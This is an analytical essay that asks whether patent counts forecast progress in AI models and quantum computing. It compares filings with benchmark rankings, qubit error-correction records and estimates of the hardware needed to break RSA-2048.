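A forecaster needs a ranking of models to compare patents with capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines many benchmark results into one index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Later in November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* placed Google's newest model third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

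| Company | US AI applications published in 2025 | Place on the index, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | Outside the top three |
| Google | 671 | Third |
| Microsoft | 585 | Outside the top three |
| OpenAI | 27 | Second |
| Anthropic | 7 | First |
| DeepSeek | 0 | Outside the top three |
| xAI | 0 | Outside the top three |

Google is the only company among both the three largest patent filers and the three leading model makers. Anthropic had the best model but filed about 1 percent as many applications as Google.

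Google's position is probably due largely to its habits as a large, established company. It patented dropout and the transformer, although papers had already made both methods public. Samsung makes phones and memory chips and can use AI in those products without building a leading model.

The result does not depend on one month's ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives positions for July 2026 on Arena, a site where users compare models without knowing their names. Anthropic was first for text, Google seventh, OpenAI tenth and DeepSeek thirty-eighth. The patent counts put Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same order, so they contain some information. But they misplace Anthropic, and four companies are too few for a conclusion.

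The patent applications date from 2023–24 and the models from 2026, roughly the gap needed for patents to be a leading indicator. Comparing the patents with older models does not improve the match. About two years before its 2026 study, IFI found fewer than five OpenAI patents, although the company had already released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Counting only generative-AI patent applications helps a little. Google then ranks first and Samsung drops to fifth, both worldwide and in the United States. But Microsoft and Nvidia rank second and third in the US, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still far behind.

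Even OpenAI's small portfolio is hard to count. WIPO reports 35 filings worldwide as of late 2025, and IFI reports 35 applications for that year. WIPO's data come partly from IFI, so the two figures may not be independent. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a press release from a firm that sells patent services, counts 69 published families, which the firm says represent about 35 inventions. OpenAI acquired 20 of the 69 through two start-ups, Rain Neuromorphics and Rockset, so attributing all 69 to its own research would overstate the number that research produced by about 40 percent.

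### Capability rose while US grants fell

US grants of AI patents fell by about 7 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI "Patent Storm" Continues with Greatest New Gains in Agentic AI* (2026). Worldwide grants reached 107,279 in 2025, up 83 percent in three years, or about 22 percent a year.

Two measures show what happened to capability. The first comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A score of two hours means that the model has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

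The second is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Its designers, François Chollet and colleagues, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) gives 52.9 percent for a version of GPT-5.2 that December. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

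| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length | 4 minutes (March) | 4 hours 49 minutes (November) | About a working week |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | Test did not exist | 3 percent (May), 52.9 percent (December) | 95.8 percent |
| US AI grants, 2023 = 100 | 100 | 93 | Not yet available |
| Generative-AI families published worldwide | About 14,000 | 37,808 | Not yet available |

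*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the task length for GPT-4, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives the one for Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest task length, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, and a current doubling time of 3.6 months. The latest task length comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

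Between March 2023 and November 2025, the task length grew 72-fold, while the number of US patent grants fell slightly. A leading indicator doesn't have to grow as fast as capability, but it should turn upward first. US patents are granted about 40 months after their priority date, so those granted in 2023 cover inventions from around 2020, and those granted in 2025 cover inventions from around 2022. The work done just before the fastest gains on record therefore produced slightly fewer patents than the work done two years earlier. A forecaster relying on patents who knew the 2025 total in 2022 would have expected progress to slow.

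Growth curves would have given the same false signal. US AI patent grants climbed steeply from 2018 to 2023 and then levelled off, which in the S-curve method indicates that a technology is approaching maturity. Rankings by growth also favoured other technologies. IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (January 2026) reported that half of the ten fastest-growing technologies related to batteries. The task length measured by METR then rose from several hours to about a week by the end of November. When ARC Prize launched a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard version, according to the blogger Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

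The fall in US AI grants has several possible causes besides a decline in invention. IBM, once the largest filer, deliberately cut back, and its US grants in all fields dropped from more than 8,600 in 2021 to just under 2,200 in 2025. IBM still concentrates on cloud computing and AI, so its AI patents probably fell by less. Lower output from the patent office is an unlikely cause, because total US grants rose slightly in 2024 and hardly changed in 2025.

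The total also combines older kinds of AI with newer ones. US patent grants for generative AI rose by 11 percent in 2025, and generative-AI patent families from US inventors grew from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. The AI total therefore obscured growth in the part of the field that was advancing fastest, as the clean-energy total did with batteries.

The capability measures also have faults. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable on its old set of tasks, so the November figure comes from harder tasks and is not strictly comparable. At an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of only 27 minutes.

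Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tasks are much tidier than real work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that models completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to using the chart to predict what AI will do in offices, but a much weaker defense of the patent counts, because even a tenth of the gain measured between 2023 and 2025 would be a sevenfold improvement.

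### Patents recognised language models late

Counting patents by technique gives a more precise test of timing. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other, one producing images and the other learning to distinguish them from real ones. GANs were the leading way to generate images for much of the 2010s. A large language model learns to predict text, which lets it answer questions, write code and carry out other tasks.

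WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report*, published in 2024, counted 9,700 GAN families and about 1,300 language-model families for 2014–2023. By 2025 the cumulative totals were about 18,800 and 20,900. WIPO gives separate figures for 2023 and 2025, so subtraction yields the rest:

*language models in 2024 ≈ 20,900 − 1,300 − 14,100 = 5,500*

*GANs in 2024 ≈ 18,800 − 9,700 − 5,245 ≈ 3,900*

| Year of publication | GAN families | Language-model families |
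|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | About 7,300 | About 420 |
| 2023 | 2,370 | 881 |
| 2024 | About 3,900 | About 5,500 |
| 2025 | 5,245 | More than 14,100 |

Language models overtook GANs in published patent families in 2024, seven years after the transformer paper, four years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Most families published in 2024 have priority dates between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so language model filings probably overtook GAN filings around the time of ChatGPT's release or soon after.

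At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a patent database held about 17 patent families on generative adversarial networks for every one on language models. The first clear sign of the change in the patent data came in 2023, when more language-model families became public than in the previous nine years combined, but by then the change was already visible in products.

Vocabulary may explain part of this delay. WIPO classified patent families by technique using their titles, abstracts and claims, and early patents on language models often used other words. WIPO suspects a similar change in wording in a related category, autoregressive models, because applicants now prefer the term "large language model". But the true number of early language-model patents would match that of GANs only if WIPO's search had missed more than nine in ten of them.

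Patent counts do not yet show a second change in technique, from generative adversarial networks (GANs) to diffusion models. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and they are the basis of widely used image and video generators. Patent families for diffusion models rose from 441 in 2023 to nearly 4,000 in 2025, but GANs still had 5,245. GAN patents more than doubled in two years, although WIPO no longer considers the technique to be at the forefront. GANs remain useful for sharpening images and creating artificial training data, so some of these filings may protect real applications. The counts would still mislead a forecaster who wanted to know which method will produce the best images.

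The total for generative AI also followed the breakthrough. WIPO counted about 14,000 patent families in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, a total that includes SoftBank's mass filings. WIPO had expected such a surge in its 2024 report, because ChatGPT had attracted research whose patents would take 18 months to appear. The forecast was correct, but it used an advance in AI capability to predict patents, rather than the reverse.

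The number of patent families in generative AI grew by an average of 45 percent a year from 2017 to 2023, so an analyst in 2021 could reasonably have called the field promising. But most of those patents covered GANs and other techniques that were not behind ChatGPT, so the analyst would have correctly predicted that the field would advance, but not how.

The number of international families grew more slowly, from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025. That is about 31 percent a year, compared with 64 percent for all families. The international share fell from about 14 percent to 9 percent, so most of the growth came from inventions that owners have so far protected only in their home countries.

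### Why the leading laboratories file so little

Some AI developers publish their methods and others keep them secret, and both choices keep inventions out of the patent record. A paper also serves as a defensive publication, which lets a company keep using an idea without paying for a patent application. DeepSeek described its reasoning model in a paper and released the model's weights. Its models performed competitively at a fraction of the cost people had assumed, yet IFI found no patents on its technology, so a forecaster who relied on patents would have missed the company.

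xAI has no patents that IFI could find either. Its founder, Elon Musk, has long preferred open source and trade secrets, and once said that "patents are for the weak". OpenAI does file, but it pledged in 2025 to use its patents only for defence.

Companies can use secrecy to protect much of what distinguishes leading models. Wright (2025), in *From Patents to Privacy*, lists training data, model architecture, tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed. A company can keep these secret immediately and without an application fee. Wright adds that obtaining a patent often takes longer than the technology's commercial life. But a company loses protection if the information leaks, and a rival who develops the same method independently may use it.

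Nobody knows how many inventions companies have kept secret. A lawyer at Finnegan, a US law firm, pointed out that no report will count the clients who chose secrecy, and that their number may be growing faster than the number of published patents. Lawsuits provide a little evidence, but only about secrets that owners believe someone has taken. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees, partly because other legal protection for AI is scarce.

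Outsiders can see little of the evidence about AI progress inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as noting that the redactions included key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Any patent application that Anthropic first filed when the acceleration began, in October 2025, will normally stay secret until April 2027.

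Another reason for the gap is that AI can improve without a new invention to patent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, showed that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computing power increase. A company that spends ten times as much on training can get a better model from a known design. IFI cites an estimate that five large technology companies will spend $741 billion in 2026, 75 percent more than in 2025. That money buys data centres and chips, but a patent count covers only the inventions in them.

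Training data are equally hard to capture in patents. A law-firm article on Mondaq about WIPO's figures argues that access to well-chosen training data increasingly distinguishes AI products, and recommends protecting the data with secrecy, contracts and technical controls.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the company's use of AI in its own research. If AI tools make researchers more productive, those researchers may also produce more patentable ideas, but whether the company applies for patents on them still depends on its policy.

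### How the law affects the count

US law makes many AI inventions difficult to patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court applied a two-step test to software. Courts first ask whether a claim concerns an abstract idea, such as a mathematical method or a business practice. If so, the claim must add something inventive, and running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court applied the test to machine learning. Recentive had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. The court rejected the patents because they applied known learning methods to a new kind of data. Wright explains that an applicant must show a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works, which a new training method may provide.

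The patent office has since become more receptive. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), an appeals panel that included the USPTO's director accepted a method for training a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. The office made the decision a precedent in November and told examiners in December how to apply it. If this encourages more companies to file, the extra applications will start appearing around mid-2027, and an analyst could easily mistake the increase for faster research progress.

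Patent law helps explain differences between countries and years. Mondaq considers AI much harder to patent in the United States than in many other places, and says US examiners apply the legal test inconsistently. Its article *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* also notes that examiners and courts have treated various AI innovations as abstract ideas.

But company policy, rather than eligibility rules, must account for most of the difference in how much companies file. Google published almost 100 times as many applications as Anthropic, though both face the same US law. Anthropic could also have filed in countries with more generous rules, yet IFI found only eight of its applications worldwide, seven of them in the United States. DeepSeek is based in China, where AI is easier to patent, and has none.

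That policy could change for reasons unrelated to research. Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată* reports, citing Reuters, that a small patent owner, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, sued both companies in Delaware in November 2026 over machine-learning patents that the inventors had applied for in 2015 and 2016. Patent suits against the two companies have been rare. If such suits become common, both companies will have a reason to build larger portfolios for defence, as chip makers did in the 1980s.

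### What AI patents do show

Patents are better evidence of where companies are applying AI. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) describes filings as an indication of where companies are aiming their research, and WIPO's ranking of generative-AI patent owners supports this. State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, has 1,144 patent families, 853 of which became public in 2024 and 2025. WIPO connects them to managing the grid, predicting equipment failures and planning infrastructure. China Southern Power Grid, the engineering company Bosch and the server maker Inspur have also entered the top 25.

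None of these companies is known for a leading model, so a capability ranking would miss them. Their patents show that power companies and manufacturers were spending money on adapting AI to their work, but not that the systems worked or that the companies installed them. Patent comparisons are more reliable between Chinese competitors, which face the same filing incentives, than between a Chinese utility and an American one.

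Patent families on generating software code rose from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025, and those on 3D models from 908 to 2,484. Families on molecules, genes and proteins fell from 523 to 397, then rose to 766. An investor could reasonably infer that companies were directing more effort towards coding tools than towards drug design. The counts don't show that AI had made less progress in biology, because a single successful biological model could matter more than hundreds of patented coding tools.

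The growth in patents on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, comes closest to an early signal in these data. IFI reports that worldwide applications rose by 59 percent in 2025 and by 137 percent over two years, which implies growth of about 49 percent in 2024. That growth might have given an analyst at the end of 2024 some warning of what WIPO considers perhaps the most discussed trend in generative AI of 2025. But generative-AI patent families as a whole grew by about 35 percent in 2024, so agents did not stand out by much. In the United States, agent applications grew by only 16 percent in 2024 and by 40 percent in 2025.

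IFI also identified these patents in 2026, using keywords chosen after agents had become popular. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess the right terms. IFI says agents' share of US AI applications rose from 7 percent in its previous study to 15 percent. If the total stayed roughly level, as IFI reports, growth of 40 percent would have raised the share to only about 10 percent, and the two-year growth of 62 percent to about 11 percent. A wider search probably explains much of the rest of the increase. Axios reported the US share as worldwide, but IFI's worldwide figure is 9 percent.

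These filings offer useful clues to companies' strategies. Nvidia, best known for chips, has the most agent patent applications worldwide with 225, followed by Google with 222 and Microsoft with 217. This suggests that Nvidia is moving into software, and WIPO reaches a similar conclusion from its generative-AI patents. But differences of a few applications don't show which company has the best agents.

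OpenAI's filings also show its interests. PatentVest finds patents on memory, computer use, code execution and systems with several agents, and describes the portfolio as a record of the company's product plans. Many of the filings closely match products OpenAI had already launched, such as the video generator Sora and the editing tool Canvas. They can show competitors which features OpenAI wants to protect, but they are not very useful for predicting what it will launch next. WIPO adds that the patents cover specific product features more than the basic design of the models.

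As with other hardware, patents should give more warning of new chips than of new models. Rivals can also take a finished chip apart, so secrecy offers less protection. But a narrow search can produce a false decline here too. US grants under H01L, the traditional classification code for semiconductors, fell more in 2025 than those in any other large technology class, despite heavy investment in AI chips. A newer code, H10D, entered IFI's top 20 that year because patent offices have moved some semiconductor subjects into new classes. Nvidia has relatively few patents under H01L. Analysts therefore need to combine the old and new codes before drawing conclusions about AI hardware.

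Some research links AI patents to company performance. Damioli, Van Roy and Vértesy (2021), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on labor productivity*, studied 5,257 companies worldwide that applied for at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. Companies with more AI applications had higher output per worker, beyond the effect of their other patents, mainly among smaller firms and in services. Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, used US Census data and found that firms with AI inventions grew their revenue about 40 percent faster and their employment about 25 percent faster than similar firms.

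These results support using AI patents to identify companies that may grow, though well-run companies may be more likely both to patent AI and to expand. The patents also predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about today's language models, which a company can use without inventing anything. Neither study tests whether a rise in an industry's AI patents comes before wider AI adoption or faster productivity growth in that industry.

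## Testing the method on quantum computing

Quantum computing should suit patent forecasting better than AI does, because progress depends on physical machines that take years to build, and the companies that build them file patents. The results are better, though still mixed. Patent counts on quantum computers began to climb years before the most important hardware results, but the lead time varied from under three years to almost ten. The counts did not predict the large drop in the estimated size of the machine needed to break common encryption.

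### What counts as progress

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. It could solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, far faster than any ordinary computer.

The simplest measure of progress is the number of physical qubits in a machine. Heat and vibration easily disturb qubits, so the error rate of each operation matters just as much. At one error per thousand operations, a common assumption in designs for future machines, a long calculation would fail. Engineers therefore spread the information of one qubit over many physical qubits to detect and correct errors. This group is called a logical qubit. Researchers measure how many logical qubits a machine can run and how often they fail.

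Another measure is the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used by banks and governments. RSA-2048 is secure because a 617-digit number is hard to factor. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. A more efficient way to run Shor's algorithm can reduce the required size without any change in hardware.

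### How fast quantum patents grew

The EPO and OECD found that international patent families in quantum technologies grew by 3 percent a year between 2005 and 2014, slightly slower than the 4 percent for all technologies. From 2014 to 2023 they grew by 20 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for all technologies. The quantum figures combine three fields with very different histories.

| Field | International families, 2005–2024 | Growth since 2005 | Growth since 2014 |
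|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5,599 | 4.6 times | About 3 times |
| Computing | 3,213 | Nearly 60 times | Nearly 20 times |
| Sensing | 928 | 2.4 times | About 1.5 times |

Quantum communication had the most new patent families each year until quantum computing overtook it in 2022. Most communication patents cover quantum key distribution, a way to exchange encryption keys that reveals any eavesdropper. Key distribution makes up about 45 percent of all the international families, but its patents are of little use for forecasting quantum computers.

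Computing patents were already growing faster than the total before 2014. If they grew nearly 60-fold from 2005 and nearly 20-fold from 2014, they roughly tripled in between, or grew about 13 percent a year. Growth then rose to about 35 percent a year. The earlier growth doesn't show in the combined series, but the numbers were tiny. If the 3,213 families followed these growth rates, there were about 13 in 2005 and 40 in 2014.

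EPO's *Insight into computer technologies* reports 451 European applications on quantum computing in 2025, 37.9 percent more than in 2024 and 130 percent more than five years earlier. That implies about 196 applications in 2020 and 327 in 2024, so growth averaged about 14 percent a year over that period before accelerating in 2025. Applications from Japan rose 170.8 percent, and Fujitsu became the largest applicant, so one company may account for much of Japan's increase.

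EPO's *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time* (2026) gives the same 37.9 percent as the growth of "quantum technologies", and Euronews' *EPO technology dashboard aims to give Europe a boost* (2026) also uses this wider label. Quantum computing and quantum technologies differ in size by more than half. Science|Business' *While US multinationals dominate, Europe is the leading region* reports 1,089 European applications for all quantum technologies in 2025, up from 186 in 2016, which is growth of about 22 percent a year.

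The EPO can count applications by subject as they arrive, without publishing them. It released the 2025 totals in March 2026, long before most of the newest applications could be published. Such totals help get around the publication delay, although many European applications come a year or more after an earlier filing elsewhere.

### Hardware milestones beside the series

| Date | Hardware | Patents |
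|---|---|---|
| 2011 | D-Wave sells its first quantum computer, an annealer | All quantum families growing by 3 percent a year |
| May 2016 | IBM opens a five-qubit machine to the public over the internet | Computing families rising quickly since 2015 |
| October 2019 | Google's 53-qubit chip runs a task that Google says would take a supercomputer thousands of years | All quantum families growing by about 20 percent a year |
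| December 2023 | IBM unveils a chip with 1,121 qubits, and a Harvard-led team runs 48 logical qubits made of atoms | Computing ahead of communication since 2022 |
| December 2024 | Google's Willow chip shows errors falling as a logical qubit grows | Last year of the EPO and OECD series |
| June 2026 | Atom Computing shows the same effect with neutral atoms | European computing applications up 38 percent in 2025 |
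| October 2026 | Quantinuum's Helios sets a record for a logical qubit | Most applications from 2025 and 2026 still unpublished |

The 2024 and 2026 results matter because adding physical qubits to a logical qubit increases its protection against errors but also adds sources of error. Below an error rate known as the threshold, the extra protection outweighs the extra errors, so a larger logical qubit is more reliable. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reports that Atom Computing reached this point while correcting errors over several rounds.

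Helios has 98 qubits, each a charged barium atom. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, its logical memory fails about five times per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 times for Willow, which uses superconducting circuits. Quantinuum (2026) says that errors fell by a factor of 12 with each increase in the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the stored information without detection. For the code it used, the number of physical qubits in a logical qubit at distance *d* is:

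*physical qubits = (3 × d² + 1) ÷ 4*

Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 need 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits. To go from five errors in a million to one in a trillion, the error rate must fall by a factor of 5 million. At a factor of 12 per step in distance, this takes between six and seven steps from distance 7, which means a distance of 19 or 21 and 271 or 331 physical qubits. A machine with 100 such logical qubits would therefore need about 30,000 physical ones. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) gives the same projection from the company's data.

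The projection assumes that errors keep falling at the same rate in a machine 300 times larger. The record also covers only storage, not calculation. The Vanguard USA, citing New Scientist, reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses for a simple operation between two logical qubits, more than ten times the memory rate. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, said it was not yet clear whether errors would stay as low in more complex operations.

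Counts of logical qubits can mislead as badly as counts of patents. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that held 30 logical qubits in only 80 atoms. Its code has a distance of 2, which is enough to detect an error but not to correct it. Quantinuum used 37 physical qubits for one logical qubit. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) tests ten studies against four conditions that Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed for a scalable logical qubit. According to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), a quantum computer used 70 logical qubits in autumn 2026 for a calculation that would have taken supercomputers years. To compare those 70 logical qubits with the 30 held in 80 atoms, a forecaster would also need to know what errors each code can correct.

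### Did the patents come first?

For the field as a whole, quantum computing patents rose before most of the milestones. Patent families published in 2015 were generally first filed between mid-2013 and mid-2014, so the research behind the increase was under way before IBM opened its machine.

An analyst would have needed until the end of 2016 to be confident that growth had sped up. At the old growth rate of 13 percent, the 40 patent families of 2014 would have grown to about 51 in 2016, but the count reached about 73. Chance alone typically moves a count of 51 by about seven, so the difference was hard to dismiss. By then IBM's release was seven months old, but Google's 2019 experiment was still almost three years away, Willow eight years and the Helios record almost ten. Unlike in AI, the patent data gave real advance warning, but an analyst could not have used them to tell which of these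 results was coming or when.

Some companies filed patents in response to new hardware. MacQuarrie, Simon and colleagues (*The emerging commercial landscape of quantum computing*, 2022) tracked patent applications by established companies and start-ups over two decades. They removed false matches by hand, which guards against problems like Nokia's stock sentence about qubits. Apart from Hewlett-Packard, which entered early and left, large North American companies started late and then filed faster after IBM's 2016 release. Most of their Asian counterparts had built their portfolios steadily for twenty years and did not respond to the release.

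Patent filings by the American companies surged after a visible machine appeared, much as generative-AI patents surged after ChatGPT. The steady growth in Asia was an earlier sign of interest in the field, but it did not indicate which companies would set the records. Fujitsu, NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi are all among the 20 largest owners of international families in quantum computing, but Quantinuum and Google have the best logical memories.

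Public funding may have driven both quantum patenting and improvements in quantum hardware. The EPO and OECD found that the quantum share of research funding rose from about 0.4 percent in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2023, in a database of grants covering 19 OECD countries and the European Union. If the same grants led first to patent filings and later to better hardware, patents could remain a useful sign of progress for as long as governments kept funding the research.

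Business data gave a different signal. Private investment and the number of organisations entering the field both peaked in 2021, with around 400 entries that year. Missing recent patents account for part of the later drop in entries, since EPO and OECD date many organisations' entry from their first quantum patent. In December 2025 OECD suggested that rapid expansion might be giving way to "more focused development and maturing technologies". That may be right about the industry, but a forecaster who took it as a sign of slower technical progress would have been surprised by the following year's error-correction results.

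### D-Wave, an early filer that built a different machine

D-Wave, a Canadian company, is the best case for patents as an early sign of a product. It had more patents than any other specialist company in Winiarczyk and colleagues' sample, which runs to 2012. MacQuarrie and colleagues call it the notable exception among start-ups, most of which began filing much later. D-Wave made its first sale in 2011. Tracking individual patent owners gave a clue that a product was coming, while the total for the field was almost flat.

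But D-Wave's machine was an annealer, which solves only optimisation problems. Its qubits start in a simple state, and the machine gradually changes the forces between them until they settle into a low-energy arrangement that represents a good solution. D-Wave later sold annealers with more than 5,000 qubits, several times as many as IBM's largest chip has. Annealers cannot run Shor's algorithm, and the error-correction records have come from general-purpose machines.

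A forecaster who ranked companies by patents in 2010 would therefore have correctly predicted that D-Wave would be the first to sell a quantum computer, but would probably have misjudged which type of machine would matter for encryption. By 2024 D-Wave had 90 international patent families and ranked sixth, behind IBM, Microsoft, Google, Fujitsu and Intel. Its sale may also have contributed to the later rise in filings. MacQuarrie and colleagues date the growth in start-ups from 2011, and by 2015 start-ups outnumbered established companies in the field.

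### Which hardware the patents favoured

The EPO and OECD sort patents on quantum computing hardware by the type of hardware. They also score how far researchers had adopted each type by mid-2025, from 0 (no role) to 3 (a standard research tool).

| Hardware | International families, 2005–2024 | Filed by start-ups | Research score for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | 400 | 34 percent | 3 |
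| Spin-based, such as single electrons in silicon | 191 | 37 percent | 2 for quantum dots |
| Trapped ions or neutral atoms | 175 | 48 percent | 3 for ions, 2 for atoms |
| Photonic (particles of light) | 101 | 47 percent | 2 |
| Other types | 281 | 38 percent | Varies |

The patent data correctly show superconducting circuits as a leading type of qubit. They also rank spin-based qubits ahead of trapped ions and neutral atoms combined, although ions have since set the record for logical memory and neutral atoms have corrected errors over repeated rounds.

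Manufacturing probably explains much of the difference. Superconducting and spin-based qubits can use many of the same production steps as ordinary chips, which suits large electronics companies that already patent heavily. Ion and atom qubits need vacuum chambers and lasers, and specialist start-ups file a larger share of the patents on them. Patent counts by hardware type therefore partly measure which approach attracted companies that often file patents.

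Counting ion and neutral-atom patents together also hides the rise of neutral atoms, the newer approach. Pasqal, a French company that builds neutral-atom machines, was among the ten largest applicants for European patents on quantum computing in 2025. Its ranking is more specific evidence of that rise than the combined count, but it came two years after the Harvard team demonstrated 48 logical qubits.

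Microsoft ranks second in quantum computing with 183 international patent families, but this large portfolio did not mean that its preferred hardware was ahead. The company has spent years on topological qubits, which should resist many errors by design. The EPO and OECD give topological materials a score of only 1 for computing, meaning that experiments have not yet established their usefulness. Some of Microsoft's patents surely cover software and other subjects, so the total doesn't measure its work on topological qubits alone.

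The record for accuracy does not settle which type of qubit will win either. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate that a million fast qubits, with one error per thousand operations, could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. A million trapped ions would take almost three months, even with a tenth of the errors, because each round of error checking takes about a millisecond. Atoms and ions make up for their slower speed with higher accuracy and more flexible connections, but patent counts don't measure any of these properties.

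### The machine needed to break encryption shrank on paper

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered the qubit estimate to less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, with a runtime of less than a week. The assumed hardware was similar, and the reduction in qubits came from better mathematics and error correction.

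Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had supplied one of the main ideas in 2024. Their method needed slightly more than half a logical qubit for every bit of the number, or a little over 1,000 in total, compared with about three per bit, or some 6,200, in the 2019 design. But it raised the number of Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that use most of the computing resources, from 3 billion to 2 trillion. Gidney found ways to avoid most of those extra gates. He also used a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that the gates consume, and a denser way to store idle logical qubits.

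Estimates of the number of qubits needed fell further in 2026. In February, Webster and colleagues estimated fewer than 100,000 qubits and a running time of about a month. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Multiplying qubits by hours shows how much of each saving in qubits comes from running longer.

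| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Up to 120 million |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Up to 73 million |
| The same design, made larger | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 million |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |

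Much of the twentyfold drop in 2025 came from accepting a longer calculation. The drop still matters because a smaller machine is likely to exist sooner. The 2026 figures save far more in total, but they assume hardware that nobody has built at that scale. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that one kind of error never occurs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its error-correcting codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. For breaking a related kind of encryption, the paper describes a flat chip with half a million superconducting qubits, each linked to four neighbours, and considers this approach better understood and probably more feasible.

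Other papers give even lower estimates. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites work by Madelyn Cain and colleagues which, according to its title, found that Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) used a language model to search for better circuits and cut the number of gates to less than half the 2019 figure.

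The effect on a forecast is large. Google's best chip in 2019 had 53 qubits, and the machine in the 2019 estimate needed about 380,000 times as many. Gidney's estimate of a million qubits is about 900 times the size of IBM's 1,121-qubit chip. Larger chips reduced the gap by a factor of 21, and published methods reduced it by a factor of 20. This comparison makes the hardware look better than it is, because it ignores how accurate the qubits are.

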